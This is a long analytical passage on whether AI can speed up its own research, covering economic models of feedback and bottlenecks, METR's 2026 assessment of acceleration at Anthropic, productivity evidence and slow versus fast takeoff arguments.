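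The data can't settle which version is right. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research computation was a third of its training computation in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and it could make the second estimate badly wrong. A later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cites a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, with 90 per cent of research and development computation going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not distort the estimate if it were constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was. The later paper calls the 2025 findings inconclusive.

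The first estimate is shaky too. It falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.893 when the price of computation is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as giving similar results, but 0.893 is below the threshold, so research effort would have a ceiling. The ceiling matters less in practice than it sounds, because the table puts it at about 325 times the original effort, and research could speed up enormously before reaching it. The smaller gain from added labour before that point matters more. A thousandfold increase in labour multiplies effort by 16 at 0.893, compared with 330 at 2.58.

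Eth and Davidson of Forethought accept that a fixed supply of chips would limit how many experiments can run at once. They reply that better algorithms have reduced the computation each experiment needs and could continue to do so. But Whitfill and Wu point out that such gains reduce the computation needed for the final training run by the same proportion. If training a given model takes half as much computation, a company can run twice as many experiments on that model. But if it uses the gain to build a better model, each experiment on the better model takes as much computation as before.

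A more promising reply is that researchers can choose smaller experiments. With more labour, they can design each test more carefully, try ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. If results from models a thousandth of the size carried over reliably, the same chips could run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. That would be a large gain, but a one-off improvement wouldn't permanently remove the limit on progress. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at extrapolating, so that experiments could keep shrinking relative to the models being studied.

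Scaling laws show that some extrapolation from small models works, but other findings may not carry over to larger ones. GovAI notes that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of training computation but relatively small ones at low levels, so researchers who tested it only on tiny models could easily have underrated it. GovAI considers the evidence on computation mixed, and nobody has shown that experiments must grow in proportion to frontier models.

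### Work that AI can't yet do

Even with unlimited chips, research could be slowed by the tasks that remain for people. Let s be the share of research that AI takes over, measured by the time it used to take, and suppose AI does that share k times as fast. A project that took one year now takes 1 − s + s/k years, so research speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − s + s/k)

As k grows, the last term vanishes and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − s). When s is one half, this is the twofold limit from Amdahl's law. If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly, research runs at most ten times as fast. If AI does that 90 per cent only ten times as fast as people, the speed-up is 5.3. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the slow tasks weak links because they limit overall progress however much the other tasks improve.

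The limit of 1/(1 − s) assumes that extra work on the automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of the others. But a company might, for example, make up for scarce human judgement by testing far more ideas. Tadepalli's formula from the previous section gives this limit when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero, in which case automating 90 per cent of tasks could speed up research at most 10-fold. With Tadepalli's own value of 0.61, the speed-up could reach about 370-fold, given unlimited AI labour. The limit is therefore very sensitive to an elasticity that nobody has measured well.

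Even a speedup limited to tenfold could produce what many people would call an intelligence explosion. At ten times today's speed, three years of progress would take less than four months. The pace would then level off at that speed as long as people still had to do a tenth of the work.

The tenth of the work left to people may also shrink. Raising automation from 90 to 95 per cent raises the limit on the research speed-up from 10 to 20 times, and 99 per cent automation raises it to 100 times. Every time the remaining share halves, the limit doubles. In Tadepalli's model, better technology reduces this share by a fixed proportion. If the share halved whenever software efficiency doubled, the limit would double along with the software, and the feedback would be as strong as under full automation. But if people always kept 2 per cent of the work, for instance because they had to approve large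 training runs, and tasks were strict complements, research could never go more than 50 times as fast.

So it matters which tasks resist automation and for how long, but GovAI found no data on this. Field and colleagues' participants mostly suspected that creativity or "research taste" would be hard to automate. Two thought that models could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling the good ones from the bad. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre while a few matter a great deal, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise those few. This may be even harder for models, because they tend to learn what is typical in their data.

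The same arithmetic applies to the software that AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that relies on two algorithms, only one of which AI can make better. If both use the same amount of computation at the start, cutting one's use to almost nothing at most doubles overall efficiency. Some algorithms are also close to their maximum efficiency. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

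AI will probably help most with work that takes little compute to test, such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where a test can require a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the easy improvements run out. The feedback loop could be strong enough to sustain itself during a spurt, but even an accurate measurement taken then would be a poor guide to the following year.

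### Data and the ability to check it

A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that a model crosses a threshold for self-improvement when it can evaluate and rank its own answers. Until recently, the researcher said, models couldn't do this. Once they can, they no longer have to wait for people to judge their work.

Models that can check their answers also need less data from people. GovAI reports that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers have partly overcome this limit in mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning, which works where success can be tested quickly.

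Much of AI research meets that requirement, but in biology the answer may depend on slow and expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data might therefore limit AI's ability to improve AI less than it limits how good the resulting systems are at everything else. Another frontier researcher interviewed was more pessimistic and thought data would determine how far self-improvement could go.

Economists and AI researchers also disagree about the extent to which better algorithms ease a shortage of data. Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case the shortage would ease as software improved. If most of the progress instead came from collecting better data, as Epoch AI has suggested, a software explosion would need a growing supply of such data.

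### The time training takes

Training a frontier model takes at least about three months. If each generation of AI systems that do research has to train the next one from scratch, improvements in software can't take effect immediately. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how much this delay would slow the feedback.

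The note starts from a median estimate that, once AI does all the research, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. In the standard model, that corresponds to an r of 1.25. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers also have to halve training time. They can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five.

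Retraining has a small effect. If it takes five doublings of software to double the pace of progress, each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last. Retraining raises the number needed to six, and each doubling then takes 89 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes the same time in both cases, growth reaches its vertical asymptote about 19 per cent later with retraining, in line with Forethought's figure of roughly 20 per cent. Retraining makes more difference if the explosion would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of software doubled the pace, retraining would raise the number needed to two, and the asymptote would come 71 per cent later.

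Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model, which gives much larger delays. It assumes that a company has just spent 100 days training an AI system that can do all AI research, and that software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025, doubling roughly once a month. The company uses half of its training chips to look for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the system with the algorithms it has found. In the version without retraining, all the chips go to research and every improvement takes effect immediately. The table shows how many months pass before the formula's result becomes infinite.

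| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 100 days | Retraining, first run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With a 100-day training run, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long. The delay is greatest at the start, because the new training has to outweigh the 100 days the system has already had. The system has the equivalent of only 1.6 times its original training after 60 days, but after 200 days it has 13 times as much according to the note's table, or 100 times according to its text.

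The 20 per cent estimate assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, while the spreadsheet assumes that runs still take 100 days when software is already improving ten times as fast. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how suddenly AI takes over the research. Frontier training runs have been getting longer, which supports the spreadsheet's assumption, but faster progress would give developers a reason to shorten them. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, a company that spent three months on a run would finish with methods that were three doublings out of date.

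Shorter training runs also depend on efficiency gains that AI has yet to produce. Whitfill and Wu report that in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. Halving the training time would take about 69 improvements of that size.

Forethought's 20 per cent estimate may overstate the delay because it treats research and training as separate steps, although researchers can keep working while a model trains. It also assumes that developers can shorten training by spreading it over enough chips. If they can't, the delay could be much longer. Neither calculation includes improvements that don't need a new model, such as better tools, further training of an existing model or cheaper ways of running it. These could keep progress going between training runs, but GovAI considers it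 unclear how much they can contribute.

Both calculations allow training runs to become shorter without limit. If every run has some minimum length, Ord's condition on generation times rules out the asymptote, though progress could still become very fast. This evidence suggests that retraining is more likely to lengthen an explosion from months to a year or two than to prevent one.

### Chips designed and built by AI

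If software feedback stalls for lack of computation, AI could help supply more by designing chips that do more calculations for the same money and by running the machines that make them. AI already helps design chips. GovAI gives the example of AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that helps lay out a chip's components. Automating production would take much better robots, which AI might also help develop.

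Past returns to chip research look high enough for strong feedback, since estimates of r are far higher for computing hardware than for AI software. But the hardware estimates are based on all research spending, including equipment, so GovAI expects the return to extra labour alone to be lower.

Feedback through chips is slower than feedback through software, because it usually takes years to manufacture a better chip and build data centres for it.

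Suppose a new generation of chips takes three years, one for design and two for manufacturing and installation. If AI did the design in a day, each generation would still take two years, and the loop would run only 1.5 times as fast. This is the limit of 1/(1 − s) again, where s, the share of the work that is automated, is one third.

Automated production could shorten the other two years, but robots would first have to be built in large numbers, and would then have to build factories, the equipment inside them and power stations. Each of these steps has its own delays. While people still did most of the construction, the feedback loop would be slow however good the designs were. It could speed up later if robots became good at making more robots and factories.

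The chip loops and the software loop can also reinforce each other. GovAI notes that in Davidson and colleagues' model, automating both chip and software research fast enough leads to explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Eth and Davidson say the supply of chips is unlikely to stay fixed once AI can do AI research, so an intelligence explosion may be more likely than the analysis of software alone suggests.

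More chips wouldn't necessarily remove the shortage of experiments, however. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the number of experiments a company can run at the frontier depends on its research computation divided by its training computation. A company that doubled both would get a better model from its larger training run, but it could run no more experiments at the new frontier than it could at the old one. To run more, it would have to give a larger share of its chips to research and accept a smaller final model.

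## Whether AI development has already sped up

AI development could speed up a lot before limits on computation, data and human work slow it down, and such a speed-up may already be under way. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal records for eleven weeks in 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic removed most of the evidence for the second conclusion from the published report.

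### METR's investigation

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, describes work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training computation, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR's researchers also interviewed key employees about 15 times, according to extracts in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic kept some topics out of the interviews and withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

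The main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Until late 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models rose at a roughly constant rate. Since October 2025, they have risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement also takes other evidence into account. Most of the staff on the project believed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team.

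METR had thought progress was unlikely to accelerate markedly. Progress depends heavily on training computation, and ideas get harder to find, so other inputs would have to grow very fast to double the pace. Zvi notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. If the number is right, Anthropic is now progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before the acceleration, and would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. What started the acceleration may therefore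 differ from what sustains it now, and the AECI graph alone couldn't show this.

The researchers also looked for obstacles that might stop progress within the next 12 months. They found no significant ones in algorithms, data, or computation for training and experiments. But they changed their minds about several obstacles as more detailed information arrived, and they have little confidence in their current assessment. The assessment also covers only a short period, so a chip shortage that began in 2028 would be consistent with it.

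METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high if the researchers have underrated causes other than AI, or if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could also be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and models may be improving faster at these than at vaguer work. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and further automation could raise them more. The index has also sometimes understated how much models' effects on the real world were growing.

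Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redacted material includes the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

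METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. That judgement is more credible because METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models and data. The published evidence for the AECI's faster growth is much stronger than that for the 80 per cent figure or the absence of bottlenecks.

### What a slope of 1.9 means

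If the AECI and METR's time horizon keep their usual relationship, a slope 1.9 times as steep means the time horizon doubles 1.9 times as often. A doubling time of seven months would fall to about 3.7 months. The slope ratio's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to doubling times of 4.7 to 2.5 months.

This is still exponential growth, with the time horizon growing about ninefold a year instead of 3.3-fold. An intelligence explosion would require the growth rate to keep rising, or to make one much larger jump.

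The seven-month figure may also be the wrong starting point. On some estimates, METR's horizons were already doubling about every four months, and dividing that by 1.9 gives a doubling time of about two months. METR's November tests of public models did not show doubling that fast. Anthropic's unreleased models might be progressing faster than the public ones, or the usual conversion between index points and task length might no longer hold.

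The estimate of 1.9 also depends on where the bend is placed. Anthropic published its own estimates when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two of them. If the growth rate changed at the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changed at the release of Claude Opus 4.6 the following February, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

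The larger ratio is mostly due to a single model. Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier, so a line fitted to that short period is very steep. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was back within about a point of the old trend. It was less capable than Mythos Preview and so didn't count as a new frontier, but in the spring the scores fit a lasting acceleration and one exceptional model equally well.

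Newer data make it less likely that one exceptional model explains the steeper line, because several strong models now appear in a row. The Indian Express reports that METR had scores for three unreleased models, called Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October. Zvi thinks the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

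Adding internal models can also mislead if researchers date them differently. Suppose a company finishes each model three months before releasing it. If the older models on a graph are dated by release and the newest by the end of training, a year on the graph contains 15 months of progress, and the slope looks 1.25 times as steep even though the pace of progress hasn't changed. A fair comparison must date every model by the same event. This mistake would be too small to explain all of the 1.9, but it could explain a good part of it.

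### One bend or a continuing curve

Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration don't yet show a clear upward trend. The April estimate with the earlier bend was 1.86. In September, according to Zvi, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report published with the model. The estimate in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 because METR included newer models.

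Adding newer models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which is slight evidence that growth is still speeding up. If growth had sped up only once and then continued at a constant rate, newer models would have been as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. But the rise is tiny compared with the confidence interval.

More data would soon distinguish between three possibilities. The table is based on an assumed old slope of 15.5 points a year and an assumed gain of about 29 points between October 2025 and October 2026. In the first case, the faster growth ends in October 2026. In the second, it continues at the same pace. In the third, the slope has risen steadily since October 2025 and keeps rising.

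| Points gained since October 2025 | Burst ends | One lasting bend | Slope keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| October 2026 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| April 2027 | 37 | 44 | 55 |
| October 2027 | 45 | 59 | 87 |

In October 2026 the three cases are identical, and six months earlier they differ by only four points. Mythos Preview was nearly six points above Anthropic's old trend, so one unusually good model can produce a difference of that size. By April 2027, the third case would be more than ten points above the second. Telling them apart would still require several models, and the range of results would be wider if the first year's gain was mismeasured.

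The choice of curves matters as well as the amount of data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. But a hyperbola can predict better than a straight line merely because growth sped up once. Evidence that growth is still accelerating would require the hyperbola to also predict better than a line with one bend, on models released after the bend.

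Data on inputs would help too. If AI is causing a continuing acceleration, the same staff and chips should produce faster gains in algorithmic efficiency, and these gains should grow as the AI systems improve. METR had access to such efficiency records, but the public doesn't.

### Explanations other than AI

Naam suggests that Anthropic was catching up. A company that trails its competitors can copy methods that already work, so it can improve faster than the leaders for a while.

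The acceleration is probably too large for catching up to explain all of it. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic gained about 14 points more than it would have at its old pace. If the leaders kept improving at about that old pace, Anthropic would have had to start almost a year behind them for the whole extra gain to be catching up. But Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a longer time horizon than OpenAI's GPT-5, so Anthropic was already at the frontier, at least on software tasks.

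The near-steady growth of the best public ECI score is harder to reconcile with METR's finding. If the leading company had doubled its pace, the best public score should have risen faster too. The extra progress may be mostly in models that Anthropic hasn't released. If so, its next releases should score well above the public trend, provided the AECI and the public index measure much the same thing. If the two indexes measure different things, Anthropic's benchmarks may have exaggerated the acceleration.

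Another explanation, from Imas and Garicano, is that spending and other inputs grew faster. METR's finding about training computation addresses only part of this, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and computation for experiments.

Spending can explain a steeper slope only if it has grown faster than before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Growth in the money available for research therefore appears to have sped up, but OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

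Suppose, for example, that one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Industry-wide revenue growth therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic itself should progress faster than before. Anthropic's research spending might still have sped up, since companies can raise money from investors and change how they divide their budgets.

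Spending and AI also partly overlap as causes. Anthropic needs chips to run Claude for its researchers, and it could pay for more chips as its revenue grew. If it ran ten times as many AI agents and its research went faster, an economist could correctly attribute the speed-up to spending, and METR could correctly attribute it to AI. The explanations have different implications for the future. A speed-up that depends on buying more AI labour each year would fade when the budget stopped growing, while one that comes from better AI systems could continue on the same budget.

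### How much work AI has taken over

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index may reflect some of their errors about what counts as leading.

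Even if the ratings are right, the work Claude leads can't by itself have doubled the pace of research. If Claude did its 26 per cent in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do the remaining 74 per cent about one and a half times as fast. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous work. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

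The index rose so quickly that people have extrapolated it. Zvi quotes Todd's calculation that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through the two values would pass 50 per cent in February 2027 and reach 100 per cent a year later. Two values are too few to tell which curve is right, and the last few per cent of the work may be the hardest to automate.

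Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index suggests. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The fourfold gain reported in the spring was the median estimate from 130 employees about Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thought the real gain was somewhat lower, according to The Decoder.

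METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for individuals doesn't mean an equal gain for the company. Many employees also have little recent experience of working without AI. One told Anthropic that they had last written code themselves about five months earlier, so their sense of how long the work would take without AI may be out of date.

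People may also count work that they wouldn't have done without AI. Suppose an agent makes ten charts in an hour that would have taken a researcher two days. The researcher may count that as a 16-fold gain, but without the agent they would have made only the two most useful charts. In its May review of the February survey results in Anthropic's Risk Report, METR (2026) had also objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing may have influenced the answers.

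A randomised trial that METR published in 2025 shows how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their own speed. As IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* recounts, METR asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks on open-source software they had worked on for years. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Most used the coding program Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, but tasks with AI had taken 19 per cent longer.

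The slowdown was measured with old models, and the estimate was uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The error in the developers' own estimates is more relevant. They thought their tasks had taken about 0.8 times as long with AI, when they had taken 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about one and a half. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, a reported 12-fold gain would really be about eightfold. But nobody has tested whether the error stays the same size when people use much better models for most of their work.

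METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but developers had become so used to AI that some were reluctant to do certain tasks without it and left those tasks out of the study. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so results from the remaining ones would understate its benefit. METR concluded that the data were only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up had become. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, to make people more willing to work without AI.

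Surveys outside Anthropic give lower numbers. METR asked 349 technical workers how AI tools had changed the value of their work in early 2026. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, but METR warns in *Featured Research* that the true change may be smaller. These workers didn't have Anthropic's internal models, so their answers don't contradict those from Anthropic.

### From code to research

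Code output is easier to measure than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026), by the METR researcher who led the original time horizon study, argues that the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. The paper assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, then applies several standard economic models of how people combine coding with other work. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

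In one such model, coding has a weight of one third in research and everything else has a weight of two thirds, so output grows with the cube root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then gives twice as much research. If half of the extra code were padding, the real increase would be 4.5-fold and research would increase about 1.65-fold. The result also depends on researchers still doing as much of everything else, which they might not if they spend more time reviewing code.

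Cotra works in the opposite direction, from the doubled pace of progress to the increase in labour it would require. Part of Anthropic's progress came from training computation, and that part didn't speed up. If it supplied half of the earlier progress, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall pace, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied a third. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

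Better algorithms also require experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of labour. Algorithms that improve two to three times as fast then require four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, while human staff numbers keep growing at their old rate, so AI has to contribute ever more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that labour would need to have increased tenfold by now.

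This is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported, but the agreement is weak confirmation, because almost any answer from the staff would have matched some reasonable choice of weight for labour. With a weight of one third instead of one half, the initial increase would be 8 to 27 times, and with labour as the only input it would be two to three times. A tenfold increase in labour is also hard to reconcile with the Automation Index. Even if Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly, people would have to do the rest more than seven times as fast for a tenfold increase.

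Cotra's point about easy ideas changes how to interpret a steady new slope. If AI had made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would speed up and then gradually return to its old rate. A lasting slope of 1.9 would require AI's contribution to keep growing, so it could be a sign of feedback even without further acceleration.

Feedback of strength s, where s is below 1, multiplies the speed of progress by 1/(1 − s). If algorithms now improve two to three times as fast as before and have settled at that pace, s is between 0.5 and 0.67, a range that includes Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of 0.56. But one year is too short to tell whether the pace has settled, and feedback stronger than 1 would pass through the same speeds as progress accelerated.

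### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic has committed to watching for an acceleration of about this size. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage risks from its models, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met only if Anthropic sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in computation or other inputs.

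Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative public description.

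METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra goes further and thinks that, on METR's evidence, Anthropic appears to have met the definition of dramatic acceleration. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

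The difference between 1.9 and 2 is far too small to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but the choice of baseline could change the answer. METR compared recent growth with the average since March 2024, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic had once sustained a rate 20 per cent above that average, the same recent growth would be only 1.6 times the policy's baseline. The policy also concerns overall capabilities, while the AECI mostly covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and that decision therefore depends partly on judgement.

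Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, replied to METR on the day its assessment came out. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

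That is a reasonable argument for withholding the methods. It is a weaker argument for withholding numbers such as the growth in research staff or in computation for experiments, because these would help outsiders test the competing explanations and reveal little about how to build a better model. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands relative to the threshold.

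## How sudden the change would be

If AI speeds up its own development, the change could be sudden in three different senses. Capability could jump, with a single new model landing far above the trend of earlier ones. AI could get from one important level to the next within months, even along a smooth curve. Or the effect on the world could be abrupt, such as companies handing a whole type of work to AI within a year. A steady doubling has no jumps, but it can still be sudden in the other two senses.

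### From two working days to a working month

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times from 16 hours to reach a month. The table shows how long that takes at doubling times of seven months (the long-run figure), four months, and 89 days (METR's figure for the period since 2024).

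| Horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At 7 months each | At 4 months each | At 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 9 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 49 months | 28 months | 20 months |

If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a working month (167 hours) around May 2027. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September 2026 gives about the same date. No model along the way has to improve on its predecessor by more than usual. A release that went straight from 16 hours to 167 would be a jump, because it would put 14 months of progress into one step.

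A smooth rise in capability has abrupt effects when many uses of AI need about the same level of it. Suppose a company gives AI any project shorter than the AI's horizon, and nearly all the company's projects would take a person between 100 and 250 hours. That range spans only 1.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, AI could do almost none of the projects for years and then, within about five months, almost all of them. If the projects were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one hour to 2,000, each doubling would add only about an eleventh of them, and the handover would take more than three and a half years.

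Mathematics may already have had such an abrupt change. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, claims that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Yet the best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen at an almost constant rate until September. The index averages many benchmarks, which could obscure a jump in mathematics alone. Models may also have improved steadily until they could solve open problems.

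Reaching a horizon of 167 hours wouldn't prove that a model can do month-long research projects. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear what horizon an "automated coder" would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It defines an automated coder as an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up.

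The kind of task matters as well as its length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, models will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. It predicts a 90% horizon of only hours or days on the same tasks. If that is right, AI will have passed the one-month mark on these software tasks while research still depends on people.

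### Slow and fast takeoff

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it.

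World output currently grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside normal experience. Suppose output grows hyperbolically, doubling in eight years, then four, then two, then one. This counts as a slow takeoff, but the one-year doubling starts only two years after the four-year doubling ends.

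Christiano's main argument was that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology before the version that changes everything. AI that is almost good enough to transform the economy would already be very valuable, so companies would use it and growth would speed up. A much better system would then arrive in a world that weaker systems had already changed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* came out in 2013, considered a sudden jump more likely, based on human evolution. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have broadly the same design, and evolution produced the difference in a few million years. Yet humans can build rockets, while chimpanzees can't build even crude ones. Yudkowsky inferred that modest improvements to a mind can have enormous effects, so AI might improve for a long time with little visible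 effect and then pass every human expert very quickly.

He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one further fission on average. In the first reactor, in 1942, the average was about 1.0006, and neutron output doubled every two minutes. A tiny change in the reactor was enough to turn decline into growth. The comparison illustrates the threshold at r = 1 well, but it supports a change in the growth rate, not a jump in capability, because the reactor's output rose smoothly.

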